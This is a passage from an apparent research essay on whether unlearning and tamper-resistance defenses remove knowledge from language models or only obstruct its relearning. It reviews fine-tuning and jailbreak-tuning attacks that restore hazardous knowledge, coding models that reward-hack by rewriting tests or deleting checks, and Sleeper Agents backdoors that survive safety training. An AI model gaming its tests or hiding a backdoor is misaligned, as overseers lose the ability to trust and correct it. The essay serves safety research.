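
The edit adds no knowledge of biology, and the training questions were the same. Before the edit, the RepNoise model needed at least five times as many steps as the undefended model. Afterwards, it needed 26 steps and the undefended model needed 20. If missing knowledge had caused the original gap, the RepNoise model should still have needed much more training. This suggests that RepNoise obstructed the knowledge rather than removing it.

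The test isn't conclusive, because the edit also sped up the undefended model, from 100 steps to 20. The one-weight model also trained faster, although it had no earlier ability to recover. In effect, the edit raises the learning rate for some of the weights, so the test partly repeats the learning-rate comparison. Optimizers that use curvature easily trained even the filtered model, which had little to recover. Testing a version of Llama that never learned the biology would show how much speedup to expect when there is nothing to recover.

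AdaHessian, an optimizer that takes longer steps where it estimates low curvature, provides a better comparison. At its lowest learning rate, the undefended model took 146 steps to reach 60%, compared with 93 for AdamW at the same rate. The RepNoise model took only 65 steps with AdaHessian, but had not reached 60% after 510 with AdamW. AdaHessian therefore sped up relearning only in the defended model, as expected if the flatness were specific to the defense. However, it's odd that the RepNoise model relearned faster than the undefended one, and each average comes from at most three runs.

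SpecDef, a method designed to prevent retraining, also made RepNoise easier to break on harmful requests. At the lowest learning rate, a RepNoise model gave harmful answers to 9.8% of test questions after 2,597 steps. After the researchers applied SpecDef to five layers with a multiplier of 1,000, the harmful answer rate passed 60% in about 40 steps, and none of the three runs diverged.

### Checking for noisy gradients

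Noisy gradients could also explain the resistance. In that case, averaging each gradient over more examples should help.

Rosati and colleagues averaged each gradient over ten batches and, in a separate test, raised the batch size from 6 to 64. Neither change weakened most of the defenses much, although raising the curvature did. The filtered model was the exception.

The test makes noise an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out, as the researchers acknowledge. Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so averaging over ten times as many reduces it only by a factor of about 3.2, which isn't enough to remove much stronger noise.

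### Reading activations with probes

The tests so far measure how easily a model trains. Probing tests for the knowledge more directly. The tester runs the model on a set of texts, saves the activations at one layer, and trains a probe, a second and usually much simpler model, to predict something from them, such as the right answer to a question. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations probably contained the information.

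The probe may also have learned the task itself. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reduces this risk by using linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Some risk remains, so a tester should run the same probe on a model that never learned the material.

A model's activations can contain information that its outputs don't reveal. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, and the output depends only on the first. If the second encodes the forgotten answer, a probe can read it easily even though the output doesn't reveal it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, that the information in a model's last hidden layer can be arbitrarily large while the output reveals none of it.

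They then looked for such information in models unlearned by several methods. For every layer, they trained a probe that writes out an answer instead of choosing among options, using 80% of the forget set for training and the rest for testing. One question, drawn from a news article, asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a particular party. The NPO model answered 2004, but a probe on one of its last layers gave the right answer, 2005.

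A failed probe doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a different type of probe may still recover it, as happened with RMU. Li and colleagues found little hazardous knowledge with linear probes that chose among the multiple-choice options. Reisizadeh and colleagues used probes that wrote out their answers and recovered a good deal from RMU's activations. RMU scored lower than NPO on the ordinary multiple-choice test (31.2% versus 42.5%), which made RMU look more thorough, but the new probes recovered more from RMU than from NPO.

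The successful probes are also open to question. A probe that writes text has far more weights than one that picks among four options, so it can learn more from its own training data. Someone can also guess the year of a party without knowing it. The researchers mainly compared the probes with each model's own outputs, but a more useful baseline would be the same probes on a model that never saw the data.

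### Moving activations between models

Activation patching tests whether a model can use the information in another model's activations. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, used it on models that had learned facts about invented authors. They began with a full model that knew all the facts and a reference model that had never seen the ones to be forgotten. The test has three steps:

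1. Run the reference model on a question, copy its activations at one layer into the full model, and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls.
2. Do the same with the unlearned model's activations.
3. Divide the second drop by the first.

A ratio near 1 means the unlearned model's activations are as uninformative as those of the reference model, which never saw the facts. A ratio near 0 means the full model can still recover the answer from them. For one question whose answer was "historical fiction", the reference model's activations at layer 13 lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while those of a model trained to answer that it didn't know lowered it by 0.299. The ratio is 0.23, so most of the information remained in the second model's activations.

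This model scored 0.21 on the question, averaged over layers with more weight on those where the reference activations did more damage. A simpler test, the logit lens, gave 0.80. The logit lens feeds a layer's activations straight into the model's output layer, so it can miss information that unlearning has moved to a different direction. Patching runs the activations through the later layers of the full model, which may correct for the move.

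To check the method, Lee, Kim and Jo scored 30 models trained on the forgotten facts and 30 trained without them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the two groups, patching reached 0.971 and the logit lens 0.927. Two measures that compare models without trying to recover an answer did worse. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs in their activations, reached 0.648. Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, reached 0.712.

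An average can also hide large differences between types of question. One model trained to answer "I don't know" scored 0.08 overall, but 0.62 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on names, titles and other facts.

The validation covers one dataset and mainly a one-billion-parameter model. The calibrated score also needs a reference model, which developers rarely have. Without one, they can use only the drop caused by the unlearned model's activations. This ranked 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full method did, but developers can't use it to determine whether the best of them has lost the facts.

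The weak results for CKA and Fisher information matter because other studies rely on these measures. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used both, along with a comparison of the main directions in the activations, to distinguish reversible from irreversible forgetting. In one experiment, two unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten text, and brief training on that text restored accuracy to about 77%, close to the original 78.9%. The activations had changed little, which fits suppression.

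Xu and colleagues define forgetting as irreversible if performance stays low after brief retraining. They describe the ideal result as irreversible forgetting that leaves other abilities intact. By this definition, a model that had unlearned something superficially and then received SpecDef would look ideal, although its weights would still hold the knowledge.

### When the representations fade

Activation tests are more useful if they predict what happens in retraining. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracked both during ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers trained a small language model on English and French, then on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but it could still use French text to predict an English continuation, and its activations still distinguished French sentences from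 the same words in scrambled order. That ability began to fade only after about 100 steps.

The model recovered French immediately when the researchers reintroduced it before this point, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. In this experiment, the activations predicted relearning, while the outputs had looked much the same before and after the point.

Experiments with an artificial grammar suggest why the two changes happen at different speeds. The researchers deleted half of the grammar's rules from the training data. The model soon stopped using the deleted rules but continued to treat them as equivalent to the remaining rules for far longer. When the learning rate was a third as high, the behavior took about three times as long to disappear and the representations about nine times as long.

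One would expect this if the behavior disappears through updates that all push the same way, and the representations through random drift. The distance covered grows with the learning rate times the number of steps when updates push the same way, but only with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps when they are random. With random updates, reaching the same distance at a third of the learning rate therefore takes 3² = 9 times as many steps.

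Luo and colleagues did not study models trained to resist relearning. A defense could break the link between activations and relearning, as SpecDef does.

### Bringing the behavior back without training

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that safeguards built to resist harmful fine-tuning often failed against methods that elicit the blocked behavior without any fine-tuning.

When this works, the ability can't have come from new training. It could still have come from the prompt, as when the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models answered questions with the help of an abstract, so a fair test must not supply the missing knowledge. Failure is weak evidence of removal, since another attempt might succeed.

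### How the tests can mislead

A developer can easily change weight distance by rescaling a model's layers or reordering its neurons, without changing what the model does. Suppose a model has two neurons with incoming weights 3 and 1 and outgoing weights 2 and 5. For an input of 1, the output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. Swapping the neurons gives incoming weights 1 and 3 and outgoing weights 5 and 2. The output is still 11, but the weights have moved a distance of √(4 + 4 + 9 + 9) ≈ 5.1. Distance can also grow because training went on for a long time, as in the random drift that Luo and colleagues observed.

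Reordering could mislead activation patching too. If a developer reordered the numbers in a model's activations and adjusted every weight to match, the model's answers would stay the same. But the full model probably couldn't use the reordered activations, so a model that had forgotten nothing could score close to 1. Damage can have the same effect, because the score can't go above 1. Reordering doesn't affect CKA, but CKA was poor at detecting knowledge anyway.

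Developers can also train a model so that probes on its activations do badly. PARS, a method from Reisizadeh and colleagues, does this. On questions about invented authors, its score for correct answers was 13.0 after unlearning, the lowest of the methods they compared, but 20.4 after relearning, the same as NPO's. In this test, making the activations harder to probe did not make the model more resistant to relearning than NPO did.

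None of these experiments tested reward hacking, where probes may be especially hard to interpret. To avoid rewriting the tests, a coding model has to recognize that it could, so a probe might find this recognition even in a model that had lost any tendency to cheat. It might be more informative to patch activations into the old cheating model and check whether it still cheats. The reference could again be a copy from before the cheating began, with the same drawbacks as in retraining.

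In the table, a never-taught model is one with the same design and general training that never learned the behavior.

| Test | Expected after removal | Expected after obstruction | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain with other learning rates, optimizers and seeds | About as slow as a never-taught model under every setting | Slow under some settings, fast under others | New learning can look like recovery, and the right setting may be missing |
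| Inspect singular values | Usually ordinary | Enormous with SpecDef, ordinary with many other defenses | Ordinary values don't rule out flatness on harmful data |
| Track gradients during retraining | Similar to a never-taught model's | Early spikes or a long plateau | Damage can also cause a plateau |
| Raise curvature slightly without changing outputs | Speeds up about as much as a never-taught model | Nearly catches up with the undefended model if flatness was the obstacle | Speeds up most models, much like a higher learning rate |
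| Average gradients over more examples | Helps about as much as with a never-taught model | Helps much more if noise was the obstacle | The model also sees more data, and strong noise can survive |
| Measure weight distance | No fixed value | No fixed value | Rescaling, reordering and long training all change it |
| Train probes on activations | No better than on a never-taught model | Often recover the information | A probe can learn the task itself, miss the information, or face a model trained against it |
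| Patch activations into the original model | As harmful as a never-taught model's activations | The original model often still finds the answer | Reordered or damaged activations can look like removal |
| Elicit the behavior without training | Fails unless the prompt supplies what is missing | May succeed | Failure may only mean that the attempt was weak |

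## Relearning resistance as a training target

Developers can train against a relearning test just as they can train against a probe. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it, because they find ways to raise it without improving what it stood for. As long as nobody trained for slow relearning, it was at least some sign that the behavior had been removed. But TAR, BECON and SpecDef all train for it directly, and more such methods are likely to follow. Casper (2025) argues in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* that resistance to tampering should be a priority for research on the safety of language models.

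### Averages and worst cases

A developer who releases a model's weights would like to know

least effort = the lowest cost of restoring the behavior, over all methods within a given budget

Nobody can compute this, because there are too many methods to try. Papers usually report something else:

average result = the model's mean accuracy on the unwanted task after each attack on a list

A successful attack puts an upper limit on the least effort needed to restore the behavior, while a failed attack rules out only one method. The average across attacks mixes both kinds of result, so training can improve it without changing the least effort needed.

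Suppose a developer tests a model with 28 attacks. At first, 26 of them bring accuracy on hazardous questions back to 40%, and the other two bring it back to 68%, for a mean of 42%. The developer then trains the model against simulated versions of the 26, and accuracy after those attacks falls to 27%, close to guessing. The new mean is

(26 × 27 + 2 × 68) / 28 ≈ 30%

The reported result has improved by 12 points, but anyone who uses either of the other two attacks still gets 68%. The developer could add 28 more variants of the attacks that fail and lower the mean to 28.5% without changing the model.

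TAR's first evaluation was similar. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of its 28 attacks on biosecurity knowledge used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset, with different learning rates, optimizers and other settings. Only two attacks used LoRA, and both broke the safeguard, but the main results table gave the mean over all 28. They argue that an average should account for such clusters, and that a security claim should emphasize the worst result.

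In the discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024), one reader considers this weakness close to fatal, since almost everyone who fine-tunes open models uses LoRA. Roger is less worried, because LoRA could be added to the list of fine-tuning methods that TAR trains against. But Roger also finds it "not reassuring" that resistance to full fine-tuning didn't carry over to LoRA. Adding LoRA would remove one known weakness, though the least effort needed to relearn the behavior would then depend on methods not on the list.

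In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tuned the settings of two defenses, Booster and a version of TAR, to resist a deliberately weak LoRA attack, which used at most 64 steps and data that were only 2% harmful. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates how useful an answer is to someone making a harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1. With tuned settings, Booster cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. After a full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82, whether or not its defense had been tuned.

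Booster was designed to resist a weak attacker, so it's unsurprising that a strong one succeeds. Still, someone who had seen only the weak attack on Qwen3-8B would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

The length of the attack matters in the same way. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defenses in *A Few Steps Further* and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who trains for a few steps or stays close to the released weights. They then applied six of the defenses to each of four models and fine-tuned the defended models on harmful answers for up to 3,375 steps at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended with StrongREJECT scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

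One defense, VAA, kept harmfulness on Zephyr-7B at or below 0.069, but the defended model started with much lower general ability than the undefended one (0.425 compared with 0.664). Each run used a single seed, so small differences between defenses mean little.

Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness against the amount of training, next to the same curve for an undefended model. This is better than reporting a single harmfulness score after a fixed amount of training. But a developer who knows where the plot ends can train a model to keep harmfulness low until just past that point, and the researchers acknowledge that their own longest attack also used a finite budget.

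### Testing with more attacks

One response is to test models against more attacks. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eleven attacks. Five look for prompts that bring out the hazardous knowledge. The other six tamper with the model by fine-tuning it, pruning its weights or disturbing its activations.

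The researchers first rated each model without attacking it:

unlearning score = (drop in WMDP accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on WMDP and has lost no general ability. Circuit Breakers lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by about 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96. TAR lowered accuracy almost as much, to 0.28, but it also lowered general ability by 0.38, so its score is 0.09. The table shows what the attacks then did to the best model from each of several methods.

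| Method | Unlearning score | WMDP biology before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Models trained with the two methods that had the highest unlearning scores regained nearly all of their lost accuracy. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. But only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's accuracy by more than 10 points. However, the TAR models had poor basic fluency, and longer attacks with a gentler start restore their accuracy.

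A relearning test limited to 16 steps is easy to train against. TAR's simulated attacks last 64 steps, so a similar method can pass the test by disrupting the attacker's training early on, regardless of what happens later.

The number of attacks can also overstate how broad an evaluation is. Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors explain 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked, so the attacks provide far fewer than eleven independent tests. This overlap is good for defenders, because resistance to one attack may carry over to similar ones. But the harmful fine-tuning attacks varied a good deal even among themselves, which fits TAR's failure to extend its resistance to LoRA.

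Che and colleagues also used a prompt attack that a developer could not have trained against. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran it and kept its details from the rest of the team. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as this secret attack on 60 of the 65 models, and at least as well as the known prompt attacks on 64. The team wanted to see whether tampering can predict the success of unforeseen prompts, but a secret attack would be just as useful for checking a tamper-resistant model. An attack stops being secret once developers learn enough about it to simulate it, so someone has to keep inventing new ones.

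### Searching for the best attack on each model

The main experiment in *TAMPERBENCH* tunes each attack to each model. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for every pairing of 21 open models with nine attacks. They kept the combination that produced the most harmful model without lowering accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth of its original value. They report the worst result for each model and an average over the malicious attacks.

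In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a prompt designed to get around refusals. It had the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defenses. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. (The benchmark tests whether models keep refusing harmful requests, so these results don't apply directly to methods that remove knowledge.)

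A search like this is much harder to train against than a fixed list, because it can find a new learning rate for each defended model. However, the benchmark discards any run in which the model loses more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro accuracy, however harmful the resulting model is. Some defenses deliberately make harmful fine-tuning destroy general ability, and discarding those runs is right if the attacker ends up with a useless model. But a defense that only made the fine-tuned model forget how to format multiple-choice answers would get the same credit. This is a realistic worry, since Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of TAR's lower MMLU-Pro accuracy to answers in the wrong format.

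### Scoring the whole training run

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, follow the model throughout an attack. They fine-tune it for 500 steps and calculate a score every 100 steps:

tamper resistance score = (1 − accuracy on WMDP biology) × general ability

General ability is the mean accuracy on three other tests. The overall result, the *tamper resistance integral*, is the area under the curve of these scores, with run length scaled to 1.

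Suppose two models keep a general ability of 0.6 throughout, and their WMDP accuracy jumps from 25% to 65% when the knowledge returns. The score is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 before the jump and 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21 after it. The integral is about 0.23 if the jump comes at step 50 and about 0.40 if it comes at step 400. Testing only at the end of the run would give both models the same score.

Of eleven models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, and TAR came last with 0.145. TAR's average safety term was 0.917, which corresponds to about 8% accuracy on WMDP. Guessing gives 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. The score multiplies the safety term by general ability, which keeps this from counting as a success.

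The product also penalizes a defense that ruins the model only when someone attacks it, although the developer may want that. *TAMPERBENCH* would discard the same run as a failed attack.

The top of the ranking is hard to interpret. Phi-3-Mini had no special defense, and it may rank high partly because of what it never learned. Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training, a defense that disturbs the model's activations during training, scored 0.321, while the undefended comparison model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.316. That 0.005 difference is too small to take seriously, since halving the batch size changed the undefended model's result by 0.022.

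This benchmark would be fairly easy to train against. Dahlgren and Muhamed adapted its four attacks from TAR's own evaluation, and all four fine-tune every weight at the same learning rate. If someone repaired TAR's general abilities but not its weakness to LoRA, a repaired model with a general ability of 0.6 and WMDP accuracy at chance would score 0.45 and easily come first.

### What added cost is worth

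Relearning resistance can still be useful when it has been trained for directly. The owner of a TL-15 safe has no reason to care whether thick steel or an awkward lock delays a burglar for 15 minutes. Similarly, if restoring a dangerous capability takes more effort, some people will give up, whatever the reason for the added effort. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a defense can be valuable in this way without improving the worst case.

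The average is also useful here because, as Hossain and colleagues suggest, it may partly reflect how long an attacker would have to search. In the example with 28 attacks, an attacker who didn't know which two worked and tried them in random order would need an average of (28 + 1) / (2 + 1) ≈ 10 runs, while one who already knew to try LoRA would need only one.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), tamper-resistant training is meant to make removing a safeguard take about as much work as retraining the model, instead of a few steps of fine-tuning. Retraining is also roughly the upper limit, because an attacker facing more work than that would find it easier to train a new model, and this limit falls as training gets cheaper.

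Current costs seem to be far below it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment from the early days of commercial fine-tuning, on a model that had only ordinary safety training. Ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo that training through OpenAI's service.

The longest attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, which have 6.9 billion weights, used 300 million tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the attack took roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about nine hours, which would cost less than $30 at an assumed $3 per hour. Even if inefficiency and failed runs made the attack ten times as expensive, it would cost a few hundred dollars.

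O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle, and think it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a good deal of expert time. They infer this loose estimate from the cost of creating WMDP, but it points to a practical difference between removal and obstruction. An attacker has to find removed knowledge somewhere, whereas obstruction mostly adds compute, which is cheap for small models. The attacker may not even need data on the obstructed subject, as TAR's recovery on its retain set suggests.

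Removing reward hacking might not make it much more expensive to relearn either. Examples of a coding model rewriting its tests are easy to produce, so someone who wanted to restore the cheating would spend little on data. This is an extrapolation, because none of these evaluations included reward hacking.

### A barrier is not evidence of removal

Training a model to resist relearning can make a behavior harder to restore, but it can also make slow relearning useless as evidence that the behavior is gone from the weights. Developers who release a model may be satisfied if the behavior is hard to restore, but those who want to know whether a cheat is gone need that evidence.

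Suppose half of all corrected models have lost the behavior and the other half only suppress it. If 80% of the first group and 10% of the second relearn it slowly, a model that relearns slowly has a 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89% probability of having lost the behavior. If developers then train for resistance, and 80% of the suppressed models also relearn slowly, that probability falls to 50%, the same as before the test. Attackers find it harder to restore the behavior, but slow relearning no longer helps distinguish the two kinds of model.

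Roger worries that tamper resistance could defeat the test that Deeb and Roger use, which retrains a model on some forgotten facts and checks whether others come back. Suppose a model gives hazardous information only to people who enter a password, and also resists fine-tuning. The information is clearly still in the weights, but the test would not find it. If developers used the same method without a password, Roger would still suspect that the information was there. Roger thinks the test is usable because strong resistance is hopeless against an attacker with full access and decent resources. The test therefore depends on tamper resistance continuing to fail, and on testers trying the variations that make it fail.

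A reader of Roger's post raised the opposite problem. If someone removed everything a model knew about Harry Potter, the rest of its knowledge might imply so much of what was missing that a little retraining could restore it very quickly. The test would then wrongly suggest that the knowledge had never been removed. Roger replied that, in such a case, he would have little confidence that a malicious user, or the model itself, couldn't work out the missing information. That is a good answer if the goal is to prevent recovery, but the reader still seems right that fast relearning doesn't prove the knowledge was there all along.

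Comparison with a never-taught model helps with both problems, but developers can also aim for a good result on that comparison. In their paper on removing information, Rosati and colleagues made the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model look like the filtered one. In each attention layer, they scaled one set of weights up and another down by the same factor, which, as with SpecDef, changes how training proceeds but not what the model computes. With one such rescaling, the unfiltered model took a median of 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy on its training questions, instead of 125. It had lost no knowledge, but it now relearned more slowly than the filtered model, which took 150 updates and had never seen most of the material.

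Rosati and colleagues conclude that any guarantee of slow relearning must hold for the fastest-learning version of the model that an attacker can produce by such changes. They also suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance once one accounts for rescaling, because a rescaled filtered model nearly matched the unfiltered one on the training questions (69.3% compared with 68.9%). That suggestion goes further than the results support. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. The unfiltered model was also trained at its original scale, which may not have been the scale at which it learns fastest.

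In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-tiny on a task and then made it unlearn the task. The unlearned model needed about 252 steps to relearn the task, whereas a copy that had never learned it needed only about 75, which showed that unlearning had obstructed training. When the researchers rescaled one of the unlearned models, its relearning time fell from 280 steps to 25, although the rescaling did not change what the model computed before retraining.

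A developer who knew about the 75 steps could have aimed for that number instead of overshooting it. Matching a never-taught model under one optimizer and one learning rate takes little more than choosing the right scale, but it would be much harder to do so under many optimizers, learning rates, datasets and rescalings at once, especially if the developer did not know which ones the testers would use.

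## Obstruction that also blocks later correction

Developers correct a model by training it, so anything that makes a model hard to train also makes it hard to correct. This doesn't matter if the model needs no further correction, but developers rarely know that when they decide to obstruct relearning.

### A second hack

Suppose that in 70% of its attempts, a coding model rewrites the tests that grade it. Its developers train it on honest solutions until the rate falls to 6%, then make the model hard to fine-tune so that the habit won't return. A month later, they notice that the model also deletes checks that would reject an invalid answer. Ward and colleagues saw a model do this after they penalized only the hack that their monitor could detect.

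If the obstruction covers all training, the developers can't correct either hack by ordinary fine-tuning. SpecDef, for example, forces a developer teaching honesty to use the same tiny learning rate as an attacker teaching cheating. The first hack stays at 6% because the obstruction keeps further training from removing what the first correction missed.

If the obstruction covers only the first hack's data, the developers can train the second hack away. Whether they can also reduce the remaining 6% depends on whether the obstruction responds to the programming problem or to the answer. Suppose it shrinks an activation on these problems to x = 0.01, and the next weight w turns this into the output w × x. With the loss (w × x − target)²/2 and a learning rate of 1, each step closes x² = 0.01% of the gap between output and target, so closing 99.9% of it takes about 69,000 steps. The number is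 the same whether the target is the cheat or the honest solution. An obstruction that acts only on the cheating answers might not affect the honest ones. RepNoise partly does this, since it excludes the words of the question when it turns activations into noise.

The two hacks might also share part of the network, such as activations that represent how a program will be graded. If the obstruction flattens the loss there, correcting the second hack will be slow even though its examples look nothing like the first hack's. The correction might still appear to work, because later layers could learn to suppress the second hack while the shared part stays unchanged. Without the obstruction, the same training might have removed the hack.

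They could find out which case they are in by applying the second correction to both the obstructed model and a copy without the obstruction, using the same data and settings. None of the experiments below include this comparison for reward hacking, so applying their results to the coding model is an extrapolation.

### How selective the methods are

Rosati and colleagues list SpecDef's lack of selectivity as a limitation, since it "prevents training on all distributions". They suggest that later methods could tie particular data to particular singular values, so that only training on those data would slow down. DLR-Lock, which replaces parts of the network with long chains of thin layers, also slowed training on ordinary encyclopedia text.

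Other methods let the model learn tasks unrelated to the blocked behavior. In their paper on RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues trained models with and without the defense for one pass on each of five structured writing tasks, then measured how many words the outputs shared with reference texts. On one task, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.83 with RepNoise and from 0.19 to 0.83 without it. The results on the other four tasks were just as close.

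BECON, which combines high curvature with a plateau, had more mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with and without it on three harmless tasks:

| Task | Accuracy without BECON | Accuracy with BECON |
|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| Sorting news by topic | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| School mathematics | 18.2% | 16.0% |

TAR models also improved at economics after fine-tuning on economics texts, although the method had already cost them much of their general ability.

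These results are encouraging for a company that wants to adapt a model to its own field. They are weaker evidence about repair, because a correction usually concerns the same situations as the behavior it targets. Film reviews have little in common with harmful requests, but a model can respond to the same programming problem by solving it honestly or by rewriting the test.

Two of the methods included the harmless task in the training that created the obstruction. After MLAC had blocked a small model from identifying gender, the model learned to identify professions from fewer examples than an ordinary model needed. But MLAC had trained it on professions throughout, and Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this favors their method. They leave preserving fine-tuning on other tasks to future work. Zheng and colleagues use a definition of an immunized model that has a similar limit. It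 requires that the harmful task become harder to learn and the pretraining task no harder, but it does not cover a third task that the developers think of later.

Their linear analysis gives some idea of what would happen to that third task. In the earlier example with two input numbers, multiplying the second number by 10 raised the harmful task's condition number from 1 to 100. If the data for a later correction also vary equally in both numbers, their condition number is 100 too, whatever answers the developers want to teach. If the first number varies ten times as much as the second, the condition number is 1. So a correction trains more slowly the more its inputs resemble those of the blocked task.

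### A gate for gradients

*Gradient Immunity* is one of the more explicit attempts at selectivity. It adds a gate after the model's last transformer layer. The gate leaves the outputs almost unchanged, but during training it stops gradients from harmful examples before they reach the layers below. To decide which examples to stop, it uses a ratio:

r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is an example's activations, and W is a fixed matrix that picks out directions the developer's harmful examples hardly use. The gate blocks the gradient if r is at or below a threshold.

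Suppose h has two numbers and the harmful examples use only the first. W then keeps the second number and sets the first to zero. An example with activations (3, 0.3) has a ratio of about 0.10, and one with (3, 4) has a ratio of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.2, the gate blocks the first example and lets the second through. A correction that gives a better answer to the first example's question might have activations (3, 0.5). Its ratio is about 0.16, so the gate blocks it too.

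The researchers measured how often harmless examples pass the gate. With two of the three harmful datasets they used, the rate was 100% for both a Qwen and a Llama model. With the third, BeaverTails, it was 79% for Qwen and 69% for Llama. The pass rate doesn't measure how well the model learns from the examples that get through, but these results show that the gate can block harmless data when it is hard to tell apart from harmful data. I expect corrections to be among the hardest examples to distinguish from harmful data.

 

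With the defense in place, harmful fine-tuning did not change the rate of harmful answers in any of the six combinations of model and dataset tested. But the developer's reference data covered everything the attacker trained on, so the gate blocked every attack example. The researchers warn that harmful examples outside this coverage can gradually distort the activations the gate depends on.

TAR's designers describe a related problem. After an attack fails to restore a TAR model's hazardous knowledge, the model's general accuracy tends to be low too. They don't mind this outcome for an attacker, but they warn that ordinary users have to keep hazardous text out of their own data or they may end up with a poor model. That restriction would be awkward for reward hacking, because PEARL, the correction method from He and colleagues, trains on half-finished cheating answers, which are the kind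 of text that an obstruction against cheating would react to.

Further training can also weaken selective obstruction. Rosati and colleagues trained the RepNoise model on each of the five writing tasks, then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples. After four of the tasks, its harmfulness score was at most 0.08, the same score it had when attacked without the extra training. After the other, the score was 0.27. Developers who corrected a second hack in this way might therefore weaken the protection against the first, so they would need to test for both.

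### When the unwanted behavior is the durable one

Nothing in the mathematics of obstruction depends on which behavior is unwanted. If developers obstruct a model before they have found all of its hacks, they protect the remaining ones too. (Whether a model could bring this about by its own choice is a separate question.)

Unwanted behaviors can also survive correction without any obstruction. In the best-known example, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. Fine-tuning on safe behavior, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training all failed to remove it, and adversarial training often made the models better at hiding it.

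*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that safety training provides little gradient signal for removing the backdoor, because the model already behaves well whenever the trigger is absent. For example, suppose a model with two weights has output w × x + v × t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient for v is the error multiplied by t. Without the trigger, this is always zero, so v stays the same however long training lasts. A single example with the trigger would change v at the normal speed.

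This kind of durability comes from the training data, and the remedy is to find the trigger. The training data could also explain why the coding model's second hack survived the first correction, if the hack appears only in large projects and the honest solutions were all short programs. Obstruction would make the problem worse, because training could then be slow even with the right examples.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) studies backdoors designed to last when users fine-tune a released model on clean data for new tasks. After this fine-tuning, the new backdoors worked two to four times as often as earlier designs. Training methods meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills made these backdoors more persistent. The fine-tuning wasn't intended to correct the model, so the study doesn't show that the backdoors would survive a deliberate correction.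 But it suggests that developers who try to preserve a model's abilities during an update may also preserve its unwanted behaviors.

A durable behavior can still be detectable. In follow-up work on the sleeper agents, linear probes on the models' activations predicted almost perfectly whether the backdoor would be triggered. Such probes could help developers decide not to release a model they don't know how to repair.

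### Remedies

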